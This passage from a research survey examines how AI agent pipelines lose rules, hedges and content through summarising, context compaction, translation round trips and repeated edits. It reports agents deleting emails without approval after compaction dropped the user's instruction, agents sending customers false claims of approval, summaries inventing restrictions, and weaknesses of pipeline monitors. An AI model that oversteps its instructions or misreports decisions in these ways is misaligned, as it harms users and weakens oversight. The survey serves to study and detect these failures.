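Summarising can strip out rules even when the prompt does not push a model to weaken them. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which one group of agents passed information to another. Each scenario contained facts that the next agent needed and markers that limited how it could use sensitive information, such as "for the coordinator only" or "not confirmed". A judge model scored how well the facts and markers survived, from 0 (absent) to 1 (verbatim). In GPT-5-mini's ordinary handoffs, the markers scored 0.954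 and the facts 0.994. With a limit of 25 words, the markers fell to 0.690, while the facts scored 0.997.

The wording of a marker also affected whether later agents obeyed it. GPT-5-mini revealed the secret in 44 of 48 outputs when the handoff contained the secret and no marker. It revealed the secret in 35 outputs when the marker was the vague "use discretion", and in 2 when the marker explicitly said the information was confidential. A vague rule can therefore be passed on word for word and still have little effect. In chains of three handoffs, leaks sometimes became rarer because the chain had lost the secret as well as the rule, so an outcome monitor could show an improvement while the record was getting worse.

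Agents that work for a long time also write handoffs to themselves. When a conversation approaches the maximum length a model can process, the software has a model summarise it and then continues from the summary, a step known as compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, followed up a reported incident in which an agent had deleted emails. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions and added, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but made unapproved deletions after compaction in 30 of them. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes failed to follow the instruction even when it was in view.

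*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6.2% of the users' requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. A language model judged what was lost, and a second judge from another model family found somewhat more loss overall. In separate benchmark runs, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of a task's three rules against cheating at each compaction, and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. For most of the models tested, benchmark scores barely changed with the number of compactions, because an agent can reread its files to see what it has built, though it usually can't find a lost prohibition there.

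It remains unclear why rules are more fragile. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the rules, though not correctly. *Facts Without Rules* tested a related idea by labelling the same markers as instructions instead of context, which had no consistent effect. Models also do not simply avoid strong words. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) found that models used "should" and "have to" less often than people did, but used "must" at least as often. However, their data came mainly from stories, essays and answers to questions, so they provide little evidence of how models summarise someone else's "must".

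### An approval that nobody gave

In the discount workflow that Ma and colleagues simulated, only the first agent saw the transcript of the finance manager's remarks. Nearly all of its summaries dropped the manager's doubt, but only 3 of 146 misstated whether anyone had made a decision. At the next step, the customer database was wrong about this in 43 of 150 runs. In the workflow's second round, the summary of the deal was wrong about it in 38 of 96. Losing the manager's doubt may have made these errors more likely, but too few summaries kept it for a useful comparison.

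Later agents tended to resolve uncertainty in favour of a commitment. In 50 runs, an agent had to combine a database entry with a deal summary that contradicted it. The agent chose the more committal version 41 times and the less committal one 9 times, and never flagged the contradiction. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a stage has to output a single answer or field value despite its uncertainty, and later stages treat that output as settled. In one run of the discount workflow, an agent noticed that the approval was missing but later sent the customer an email saying it had been given.

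The sales agent, who could edit or hold the email, caught the drift in 35 of the 60 runs where it did not reach the customer, and the drafting stage caught it in 16. False statements about the decision or the request for approval still reached the customer in 38 of the 150 runs. Only about 100 runs sent an email, so more than a third of the emails sent contained such a statement.

Removing the time pressure cut false emails from 9 to 5 in 30 runs, partly because agents sent fewer emails. The number of unsent emails rose from 9 to 17. Telling agents to prefer the less committal version when records disagreed also cut false emails to 5, without reducing the number sent. With 30 runs in each condition, either improvement could be due to chance.

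False approvals were much rarer in a test that was not built around a misleading database. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared summaries that two small open models wrote for themselves with a record of what they were allowed to do. In new runs of the test tasks, 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's contained an approval that the record did not support. Invented restrictions were more common, at 1.2% and 2.4%. One summary required approval for release notes that the agent was free to publish. These figures are minimums, because the two AI readers checked only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. A detector therefore has to look for conditions that have gained force as well as those that have lost it.

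### When losing a hedge is good summarising

A summary that kept every "probably" and "in my view" would hardly be shorter than its source. On this view, many of the first summaries in the discount workflow were adequate. A colleague might not need to know how tentatively the manager spoke, as long as the summary made clear that the pricing committee had to decide and had not yet received a request. Most of the hedges dropped at the first step never led to a false email.

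But the need for brevity doesn't explain all of the loss, since people who summarise also have to be brief and they overgeneralise less. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those written by people.

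A task specification can settle whether a model may drop a hedge by stating which later decisions depend on it. A model could drop the word "provisional" from one reading in a chart of average pressure over the year, but not in the record that the maintenance crew uses.

For obligations, the specification can also list the permitted changes. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) lets an authorised agent preserve an obligation, update it on stronger or newer evidence, resolve a conflict between versions, narrow it to what the evidence supports, or defer it. A deferral is valid only if the policy permits delay and the agent names an owner, a condition and a later deadline. Leaving an approval to an unnamed later stage would be invalid. So would changing "must not be reopened until the pressure test passes" to "pressure test recommended", since no new evidence justified the change.

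A list of permitted changes doesn't help if an obligation can disappear without anyone noticing. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) addresses this with a rule for deliveries that need rescheduling after a road closure. The new plan has to account for every earlier commitment that is still in force, and the system rejects it if one is missing. The check uses the old list of commitments, so an agent can't pass by submitting a shorter list. This works when the commitments are separate entries in a record. In free text, a detector first has to recognise that "recommended" is weaker than "must". A test of whether one text entails the other might do this.

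## Round-trip translation: what a pass and a failure show

Suppose one stage of a pipeline translates the technician's note into German for a crew abroad, and nobody at the sending end reads German. The operator can have a model translate the German back into English and compare the result with the original note. If "must not be reopened" has come back as "may be reopened", at least one of the two translations is wrong. This check, called round-trip translation, has a forward step (here English to German), a return step (German to English) and a comparison in the starting language. Mohamed and colleagues ran up to 100 such loops to see how errors accumulate, but a check needs only one, with a change in meaning taken as a sign of error.

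The check needs no reference translation, so it works on text that nobody has translated. It also compares two English texts rather than texts in two languages. This is useful because, as *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) points out, language models are unreliable judges of text in languages they have seen little of. A model that knows English well can compare an English text with the version translated into Fijian and back, without knowing any Fijian.

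In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) trace round-trip checks of translations to Richard Brislin's 1970 article "Back-translation for cross-cultural research". Engineers later used back-translation mostly to produce training data for translation systems, and some have applied round trips to documents and program code.

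### Four assumptions behind the check

The crew will act on the German text, but the comparison involves only English. To conclude anything about the German, the operator has to assume four things:

- Errors in the forward translation survive the return and show up in the final English.
- The return step adds few errors of its own.
- Errors in the two directions do not cancel.
- The forward step did real work, so the middle text really is a translation.

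A round-trip check may fail even when the forward translation is good, if the return step adds many errors of its own. A bad translation can also pass, because the return step may correct the forward errors or make errors that cancel them out, or because text that was copied instead of translated comes back unchanged.

*SemMT* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the check worked. The paper's program uses round trips to test translation software. In December 2020, Google Translate translated an English phrase about households "not containing only young people" into Chinese that described households containing only young people. The translation back into English kept the mistake, so it also lacked the "not".

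Other errors in the forward translation disappear on the return. Suppose a weak model translates "Inspect the seal on valve B-12" into German and uses *Robbe*, the animal, for "seal". A competent return step translates *Robbe* as "seal", and the English comes back perfect. Errors of politeness can also disappear. German has a formal and an informal word for "you", so a message that addresses a customer too familiarly comes back as ordinary English. Crone, Power and Weldon (2020) note in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* that mistakes in German grammar may leave no trace either.

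The return step can also repair a bad translation. *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (Moon, Cho and Park, 2020) gives the example of "Kim Jong Un", which becomes "Kim" in the forward translation and "Kim Jong Un" again on the return. A model trained on a lot of news can infer which Kim the text is about, but a reader of the forward translation may not know. The model cannot restore a missing gauge reading this way, so a round trip should be better at catching a lost measurement than a lost piece of common knowledge.

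The return translation also introduces errors, which made up 26% of the mistranslations that Cao and colleagues detected. An operator checking only the forward translation would have investigated those sentences unnecessarily. Some sentences fail almost regardless of the model. Burkert and colleagues excluded puns and deliberately ambiguous sentences from their benchmark because a translator usually has to choose one meaning, and the return translation cannot recover the other.

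Errors can cancel when one model misreads a word the same way in both directions. The German word *eventuell* looks like "eventually" but means "possibly". Suppose a model confuses the two and translates "The valve must eventually be replaced" as *Das Ventil muss eventuell ersetzt werden*. A German crew would read this as saying that the valve may have to be replaced. On the way back, the same model turns *eventuell* into "eventually" and reproduces the source exactly, so the check passes even though the German version turned a requirement into a possibility.

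A system can pass a round-trip test without translating anything. Crone and colleagues found sentences in a 2020 dataset that the forward system had copied word for word instead of translating into German. The return step had nothing to change, so the two English texts were identical and received a perfect score. Most of these sentences consisted of names of books, people, places or institutions. Human scores for them varied widely because it is debatable whether a German text should keep a name like "University of California" in English.

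A different return model would probably expose the confusion over *eventuell*, but any model that knows German would turn *Robbe* back into "seal". Copying needs a separate test. A program can compare the forward text with the source and flag nearly identical pairs, although it will also flag some correct translations that are full of names.

### The dispute over the method

Early tests suggested that round trips were a poor guide to translation quality. Harold Somers reached that conclusion in *Round-Trip Translation: What Is It Good For?* (2005) after scoring forward translations against a human reference and round trips against the source. If round trips measured quality, the two scores should have risen and fallen together, but the correlation between them was low.

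Both scores relied heavily on BLEU, which counts the word sequences two texts share and so penalises good paraphrases. In an example from Moon and colleagues, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately". This round trip ranked 1,947th out of 1,997 by BLEU score. According to Crone and colleagues, Somers acknowledged the dependence on such scores and wanted to repeat the work with human ratings.

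In 2006, Menno van Zaanen and Simon Zwarts used several translation systems to translate the text back, which should reduce the effect of any one system's errors, but they still rejected the method. Milam Aiken and Mina Park got a more favourable result in 2010. People scored both the one-way translations and the round trips, and the two sets of scores had a significant positive correlation.

Moon and colleagues then replaced BLEU with measures that compare meaning through embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. They took 22 English–German systems from a 2019 competition, whose translations people had already scored, and used Google Translate to translate every output back. Across the systems, BLEU on the round trips correlated with the human scores at 0.80, and the better of two embedding measures at 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. When a much weaker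 system did the back-translation, the correlations dropped to 0.51 and 0.79. So the original objection to round-trip translation was partly an objection to BLEU.

Other language pairs gave less support. For translations out of English, the correlation for the same embedding measure ranged from 0.07 for Chinese to 0.97 for Kazakh. It tended to be high where the competing systems differed widely in quality. When the team kept only the best few systems for a language pair, the correlation usually moved towards zero or became negative, as did the correlation for BLEU with a human reference.

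A better return system did not always make a better detector. Systems from Microsoft and Facebook translated German into English about equally well by BLEU, but round-trip scores agreed more closely with human scores when Microsoft's system translated the text back. Facebook's system had trained on the same kind of news text as the systems under test. Moon and colleagues suggest that such a system may repair faulty translations, as in the Kim Jong Un example, making good and bad systems harder to tell apart.

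Terry Yue Zhuo and colleagues also defended the method in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2023). Skorobogat and colleagues cite this paper and the one by Moon and colleagues for the view that copying spoiled the test for older, statistical translation systems but not for neural ones. The copied sentences in the 2020 dataset suggest that copying had become rarer but had not stopped.

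### Two benchmarks from 2026

Lost in Translation, the benchmark by Skorobogat and colleagues, passes each of 200 English texts through four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and then back to English. It uses eight such chains, for a total of 1,600 samples. The texts include scientific abstracts, slang, and passages whose meaning depends on politeness or implication. A judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the original and final English texts and applies MQM penalties of 1, 5 or 25 points for minor, major and critical errors. The main result is the share of texts that score at least 80. If scores start at 100, a text with four major errors still passes, so this threshold would be far too lenient for monitoring a safety instruction.

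The team reports a rank correlation of 0.94 with ratings from LMArena, a site where people compare answers from different models. The figure comes from simple round trips through seven widely used languages, such as French and Korean, and not from the four-language chains. It also covers only six model configurations: three models, each with and without extended reasoning. Spearman's rank correlation is

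ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. With n = 6, a value of 0.94 means that the two rankings were identical except that two neighbours had swapped places. Chance would produce a match at least that close in 6 of the 720 possible orderings, or 0.8% of the time. This is decent evidence that round trips can rank models. But visitors to LMArena rate answers to all kinds of requests, so their votes do not show whether any particular translation was right.

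On the four-language chains, scores fell sharply for languages with little training data. Gemini-3-Flash, the best model in the test, passed 97.0% of texts on the chains of high-resource languages and 59.2% on the two low-resource chains, one of which runs through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani. Gemma-4-31B fell from 89.0% to 32.0%, and Qwen3-235B with reasoning fell from 80.0% to 1.2%. Newer models have replaced these. The benchmark can't show which of the five translations in a chain went wrong, because the judge receives only the first and last texts.

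Skorobogat and colleagues also tried to answer the classical objections. They wrote 60 sentences full of idioms, words with several meanings, shifts of tone and misleading grammar, and sent them through the same eight chains, for another 480 samples. The average pass rate was 41.3%, against 52.6% on the main set, but the models' ranking hardly changed (ρ = 0.95). The team concludes that round trips largely overcome these objections when the models follow instructions.

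That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Somers's objection was that a good round trip can hide a bad forward translation, and the extra test only compares one set of round-trip scores with another. If both sets miss the same errors, the rankings will still agree. The team also noticed, from reading samples, that stronger models often keep an awkward translation awkward on the way back instead of smoothing it over. This observation is more relevant because such behavior would make forward errors easier to see, but the team gives no count of how often it happened.

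Burkert and colleagues at the translation company RWS had each model translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back, with one language per round trip. The return step ran as a fresh request, so the model could not repeat the original. Three small models from different companies then scored from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning had survived, using a written note of what each sentence had to convey. The results confirmed the gap between languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 50 hardest sentences averaged 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian across all models. The gap is narrowing, since the average for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 between the oldest and newest models in the sample.

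To check the judges, three professional linguists scored 300 round trips from 12 languages, chosen to include equal numbers of bad, middling and good results. The three judges' average score correlated with the linguists' average at 0.78, slightly above the typical agreement between two linguists (0.71). Agreement was as good for low-resource languages as for the others, as expected when the judges read only English.

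The linguists did not see the middle text either, so their scores show that the judges compare two English sentences well, but not that a close match means a good translation. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a round trip can succeed by luck or through errors that cancel, and that a failure doesn't reveal which direction caused it. A linguist who knew the middle language might have spotted a clumsy literal rendering that came back as fluent English.

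While looking for harder test sentences, the team learned which changes still appear in strong models' round trips. Numbers, dates, idioms and words like "must" and "may" came through almost unchanged. The models most often failed to preserve who had done what, particularly when a passage mentioned two people of the same gender. "She dismissed his concerns" could come back as "the concerns were dismissed". Deleting the person would be serious in the discount workflow described earlier, where the question was who had approved a price.

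### Ranking systems and flagging one handoff

A noisy score can be good enough for choosing the translation model that makes fewer errors overall, but nearly useless to a pipeline monitor for deciding whether to let one particular text through. If the score of each sentence is its true quality plus random noise, averaging over n sentences divides the typical size of the noise by √n. With 2,000 sentences, the noise shrinks by a factor of about 45, but a monitor has only one sentence to score, so its noise isn't reduced.

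In the study by Moon and colleagues, the embedding measure that ranked the 22 English–German systems with a correlation of 0.95 did much worse at deciding which of two translations people had preferred. It scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly. For German into English it scored −0.09, slightly worse than guessing. Measures that used a human reference were also unreliable on single sentences, though less so. The best of those reported averaged 0.45 for translations out of English, or about 72% of pairs in the right order, compared with 0.27 for round-trip scoring.

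Crone and colleagues tested only single sentences. They took 7,000 English–German pairs from the 2020 dataset, translated the German back with Google Translate and compared the two English texts with four embedding models. The correlation with human scores was between 0.07 and 0.11. For English–Chinese it was 0.25, higher than the organisers' baseline of 0.19.

Part of the disagreement came from the human scores. In one case the German amounted to "Wakan Tanka is a Wakan Tanka Wakan Tanka", losing everything the source said about religious beliefs before 1890. People gave it an average of 87 out of 100, while the round trip correctly scored far below average. In another case, a wrestler who "vacated" a title came back as having "left" it. The round trip scored well, though people gave the German 12.7 out of 100. Crone and colleagues found this too harsh, but the German verb, *verließ*, is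 the one used for leaving a room or a person, so the human scorers may have seen a flaw that didn't show in the English.

Cao and colleagues ran the test closest to what a monitor does, setting a threshold and flagging every sentence that scored below it. They concentrated on quantities and logical words, such as "at least" and "not", and converted each sentence into a formal pattern before comparing. When they compared their method with other testing tools, they removed all cases with a faulty return translation, so that only forward errors counted. One version of their method then had a recall of 71% and a precision of 47%. More than half of its alarms were false even without return errors, because the comparison itself made mistakes. The team had also picked the threshold that worked best on the same sentences.

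The published figures imply that about a quarter of these forward translations were wrong and that the method flagged 26% of the correct ones. With the same recall and false alarm rate, in a pipeline where only 5% of translations are wrong, about 12% of the flagged translations would be wrong. The translations date from 2020, and a current model would probably compare the sentences better. So far, though, round trips have produced strong results only for ranking systems, and the evidence for flagging single texts is much weaker.

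### What one alarm points to

A worked example shows how far a single result can be trusted even if the comparison makes no mistakes. Suppose that 5% of forward translations are wrong and that 80% of those errors are visible after the return. Suppose also that the return step adds a visible error of its own to 8% of texts, regardless of whether the forward translation was right. For 10,000 texts, this gives:

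- 500 wrong forward translations. The check reveals 400 of them directly. The return adds an error to 8 of the remaining 100, so 408 raise an alarm and 92 pass.
- 9,500 sound forward translations. The return adds an error to 760 of them, which raise false alarms.

The check therefore raises 1,168 alarms, of which 408 involve a real forward error. Of the 8,832 texts that pass, 92 contain one. An alarm raises the chance of a forward error from 5% to only about 35%, and a pass lowers it to about 1%.

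These numbers would still be good enough for ranking systems. If a second system made forward errors in 10% of texts, the same check would flag 15.4% of its output, compared with 11.7% for the first. In a test of 2,000 texts per system, the check would misrank the two less than once in a thousand tries, even though most of the alarms for the better system would be false. This works only if both systems use the same return model. In both of the 2026 benchmarks, each model translates its own output back, so its score reflects its skill in both directions.

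In languages that a model handles poorly, an alarm is more likely to indicate a forward error, but a pass is much less reassuring. If 40% of forward translations are wrong and the return translation adds errors to 30% of texts, about 66% of alarms and about 12% of passes involve a forward error.

A second return model can help to separate the two sources of error. It translates the same German text back independently, and the operator then chooses a rule. If the two models' successes and failures are completely independent, the results for 10,000 texts are:

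| Rule | Alarms | Forward errors caught | Alarms with a forward error | Passes hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One return model | 1,168 | 82% | 35% | 1.0% |
| Two models, alarm if both returns differ from the source | 394 | 67% | 85% | 1.7% |
| Two models, alarm if either return differs | 1,942 | 97% | 25% | 0.2% |

Raising an alarm only when both back-translations fail removes most of the false alarms, because two independent models rarely mistranslate the same correct translation, but it also misses more forward errors. Raising an alarm when either one fails catches almost all forward errors but overwhelms the operator with alarms. The stricter rule also takes little extra computation, since the second model has to translate only the 1,168 texts that failed with the first.

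Real models are not fully independent. No return model will reveal that *Robbe* was the wrong kind of seal, and both models are likely to mistranslate a difficult sentence. Suppose the same 100 forward errors stay hidden whichever return model is used, and half of the errors the first return model adds recur with the second. If an alarm requires both returns to fail, only about 52% of alarms involve a forward error, instead of 85%. If either failure is enough to raise an alarm, about 1% of passes still hide an error, which is no better than with a single return model.

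Two models from the same company, or trained on mostly the same text, may share more errors than that. An operator can estimate the overlap by having someone who reads German check a sample of alarms and passes. For each alarm, that person needs to see the source, the German text and the returned English side by side. The program by Cao and colleagues presents its suspected errors this way.

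## Round trips for editing, code and other reversible tasks

Translation is one of many tasks a model can undo. A model can also convert dollars to euros and back, or split a document into parts and rejoin them. A round trip can test any stage that has an inverse.

Let s be the starting document, x→ the instruction for the stage and x← the instruction for its inverse. A model M produces

t = M(s; x→), and then ŝ = M(t; x←).

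The reconstruction score is sim(s, ŝ), where sim measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and a perfect model scores 1. In a live pipeline the return step is only a test, so the operator discards ŝ and passes t to the next stage.

To study longer chains, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, kept ŝ and put it through another round trip with a different pair of instructions, then another. They call this a round-trip relay. Each round trip takes two interactions with the model, so the score after k interactions is

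RS@k = sim(s, ŝ_(k/2)),

where ŝ_(k/2) is the document after k/2 round trips. The comparison is always with the original document, so the score measures drift from the source.

One of their tasks starts from the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The forward instruction tells the model to split the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. The return instruction tells it to merge the files into one ledger in order of date. Suppose the ledger has 200 entries and the model makes a mistake while splitting it, then merges the files perfectly:

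| Mistake in the split | Ledger after merging | Does the score fall? |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves out an entry | 199 entries | Yes |
| It copies $86 as $68 | The wrong amount | Yes |
| It puts a train ticket in the file for meals | The ticket is back at its date | No |

The misfiled ticket is a real error for anyone who uses the separate files, but merging by date undoes it. Conversely, if entries share a date and the split does not record their order, even a perfect merge may swap them. The researchers' rules for writing tasks therefore required information about order whenever a model had to split or merge files.

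Merging by date is also simple enough for ordinary code. If a script replaced the model in the return step, that step would add no errors, so a missing entry would point to an error in the split.

### The DELEGATE-52 benchmark

Laban and colleagues at Microsoft released their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, in April 2026. It has 310 work environments across 52 professional domains, including Python code, crystallography, recipes and sheet music. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, several pairs of editing instructions, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which are on a related topic but irrelevant to the edits. The team wrote a separate scoring program for each domain to compare content and ignore harmless changes of form.

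Nineteen models each completed ten round trips (20 interactions) per environment. Every edit ran in a new session, so the model had no memory of earlier edits. Most environments had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so some pairs recurred later in the relay. The average model lost half the content. The table gives scores out of 100 for six models and the share of runs in which the score fell by 10 points or more in a single round trip.

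| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a drop of 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The team counted a model as ready for a domain if it scored at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, met this threshold in 11 of the 52 domains. Python was the only domain in which most models met it, with 17 of the 19 preserving the code almost perfectly. In a Hacker News thread about the paper, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the user jonmoore asked whether the Python result might be an artefact of how the team scored it. The question is reasonable because the 52 scoring programs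 may not penalise equally serious errors equally.

Four models continued to 100 interactions. GPT-5.4 scored 72.9 after 20 interactions in this longer run and 58.7 after 100, while GPT-4.1 fell from 49.3 to 33.3. The losses slowed but did not stop. If GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3% of the remaining content on every round trip, as it did on the first, its score would have been about 56 after 20 interactions and 5 after 100. As in the relay of news stories described earlier, a constant survival rate models a long chain poorly.

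These scores are from early 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the table. OpenAI's score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, released 16 months apart, so the size of the loss can change quickly. *DocOps*, a July 2026 benchmark of 210 document tasks, gives some later evidence on the same difficulty. In its tests, agents did substantially worse when a task required them to track more steps or preserve a file's native structure. It does not use round trips, so its results don't update the scores above.

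### Longer documents, irrelevant files and tools

Laban and colleagues also varied the conditions for GPT-5.4:

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| No distractor files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| Basic tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |
| One edit repeated ten times | 94.0 | 87.1 |
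| Varied edits, same documents | 94.7 | 66.9 |

The document-size tests used only five domains and no distractors, and the repetition tests used one environment from each of 50 domains. Their scores are therefore comparable with each other but not with those from the main experiment.

Removing the distractors made little difference at first. After two interactions, four OpenAI models scored between 0.8 points lower and 3.3 points higher without them. After 20, the models scored 2.8 to 8.4 points higher without them. A short trial would therefore have understated the effect of irrelevant files.

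The effect of document size also grew with the length of the interaction. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. The team concludes that document size and interaction length multiply each other's effects. The growth could also come from losses adding up, since a small extra loss on each of ten round trips can total up to ten times the loss from one, and here the total grew about fivefold.

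The result for tools caused more dispute. In the main experiment, a model had to write out the full edited document each time. In the version with tools, it could read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four models tested this way scored 2.7 to 9.1 points lower with tools after 20 interactions.

In the Hacker News thread, the user simonw objected that a model that reads a file and then writes the whole file again is still copying everything. Current coding agents usually have commands that replace or insert specific text and leave the rest alone. The test's tools had no such commands, although a model could do this by writing a short program.

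The details of the experiment partly support this objection. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 wrote out the files themselves in 75% and 81% of tasks, and scored 9.1 and 8.4 points lower with tools. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did so in about half of the tasks, used code more often, and scored only about 3 points lower with tools. They are also stronger models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. Targeted replacement would help less with a task like splitting the ledger, which moves every entry.

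The researchers replied to the wider discussion in May 2026, in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking between steps, and agree that their simple tools do not represent production systems. Such systems can reduce the losses with verification loops and software made for a particular kind of document, but the note gives no scores for one.

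For a small edit, software can guarantee that the rest of the text stays the same. *Synapse* (2026) describes a method for repairing the written instructions, called skills, that AI agents follow. The model proposes replacements for particular stretches of text, and ordinary code inserts them. If the stretches do not overlap, any passage outside them reappears unchanged, shifted by

δ = Σ (length of new text − length of old text),

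where the sum covers the edits before that passage. Replacing "provisional" (11 characters) with "confirmed" (9 characters) moves all later text two places to the left and changes nothing else. A program can verify this character by character.

The guarantee does not cover the new words themselves. If nobody has confirmed the reading, "confirmed" is false even if the software inserts it correctly. *RevGuard* (2026) adds a different safeguard for documents that several parties may change at once. It checks whether an edit is authorised for the version it applies to.

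### How the damage is distributed

Most of the loss in DELEGATE-52 came from a small number of bad round trips. Laban and colleagues counted a fall of at least 10 points in one round trip as a critical failure. These failures accounted for 80.9% to 97.0% of all points lost, depending on the model. The stronger models had fewer critical failures, and had them later, but still often lost 10 to 30 points at once when they failed.

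An operator can easily miss failures of this kind in a small trial. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure on the first round trip in 6.5% of runs. At that rate, about half of all ten-document trials would contain no critical failure, and the model would look almost perfect in those trials.

The number of points lost is only a rough guide to the harm. One wrong amount among 200 ledger entries might lower the score by less than a point and still cause a wrong payment. A monitor that raises an alarm only at a drop of 10 points would have caught most of the lost content in this benchmark, but it might have missed the errors that matter most to a particular user.

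The team also separated missing content from wrong content by counting elements such as ledger entries or recipe ingredients. If n_ref is the number in the original and n_gen the number that came back, then

coverage = min(n_gen / n_ref, 1),
deletion = 1 − coverage,
corruption = coverage − score.

For example, if 95 of 100 entries return and the score is 0.80, deletion accounts for 0.05 of the loss and corruption for 0.15. In 38 domains where such counts made sense, deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, two of the weakest models. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, deletion explained only 22% to 27%.

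If those proportions hold for the full benchmark, GPT-4o lost about 24 points to corruption and Opus about 20. Opus's advantage would then come almost entirely from deleting less. That would make its remaining errors harder to find, because a document with the right number of entries looks complete.

The counting method sometimes exaggerates corruption. If a model drops five entries and invents five others, the coverage is 1 and the method records no deletion. In a separate analysis, the team labelled individual failures by type and found a smaller contrast, with deletion making up 28% of failures for Opus and 43% for GPT-4o. Corruption was more common than deletion for every model in that analysis, including the weak ones.

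Laban and colleagues warn that performance after two interactions does not always predict performance after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after the first round trip, but Kimi finished nearly 16 points ahead. Such cases were exceptions, and across all 19 models the rank correlation between scores after two interactions and after 20 is 0.97. A short test can therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but it gives little idea of how much content the chosen model will lose.

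Repeating the same edit in a test also makes a model look more reliable than it is. When GPT-5.4 performed a single forward and return pair ten times, its final score was 87.1, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied. For the other three models in this test, the difference was between 18 and 22.5 points. The team suggests that a repeated edit soon settles into a stable but imperfect cycle, much as repeated paraphrasing does, while each new kind of edit creates new opportunities for error. A realistic trial needs a mix of the edits the pipeline will perform.

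### Whether a good score means good work

An editing round trip depends on the same assumptions as a translation round trip. A model that returns the ledger unsplit and then "merges" it gets a perfect score, just as copied sentences did in translation. Adding text without changing the original is nearly as easy to undo, because the return step only has to delete the addition. The team therefore wrote tasks that required the model to rework the existing content.

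To check whether the models had attempted the edits, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to classify 12,409 steps. For each step, it received the instruction and the documents before and after the edit, and chose one of eight categories, such as a full attempt, a partial attempt, a cosmetic change or no change. It classified 93.8% of the steps as full or partial attempts. Among steps from round trips that scored below 20, the figure was still 82.3%, so most very low scores came from failed attempts at the edits.

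The high scores are less reliable. The judge classified 16.7% of all steps as partial attempts, and 9.5% of steps from round trips that scored 98 or more. A model that separates only some of the expense categories has less to put back together, so its score may overstate how well it could do the whole task. The judge also assessed only whether a model had tried, not whether its result was correct. The team deliberately sampled from every range of scores, so these percentages do not describe a typical run.

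As evidence that forward errors survive the return, Laban and colleagues report that the low-scoring documents they inspected by hand consistently showed real damage. But errors like the misfiled train ticket produce high scores, so finding them would require inspecting round trips that passed.

The researchers think errors in the two directions are unlikely to cancel, because a language model's output is partly random. But errors from a consistent misunderstanding can still cancel, as in the *eventuell* example. Suppose the instructions give an exchange rate of 0.80 euros to the dollar, and a model divides where it should multiply and vice versa. It turns $100 into €125 instead of €80, and then €125 back into $100. Using a new session for each step keeps the original amount hidden from the model, but the model can still make the same mistake about the rate.

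The scores also suggest that some damage was undone later in the relay. GPT-5.4's drops added up to an average of 32.7 points per run, but it finished an average of 28.5 points below a perfect score, so other round trips must have raised its score by about 4 points in total. Those gains could have come from genuine repairs, lucky guesses or changes that happened to satisfy the scoring program.

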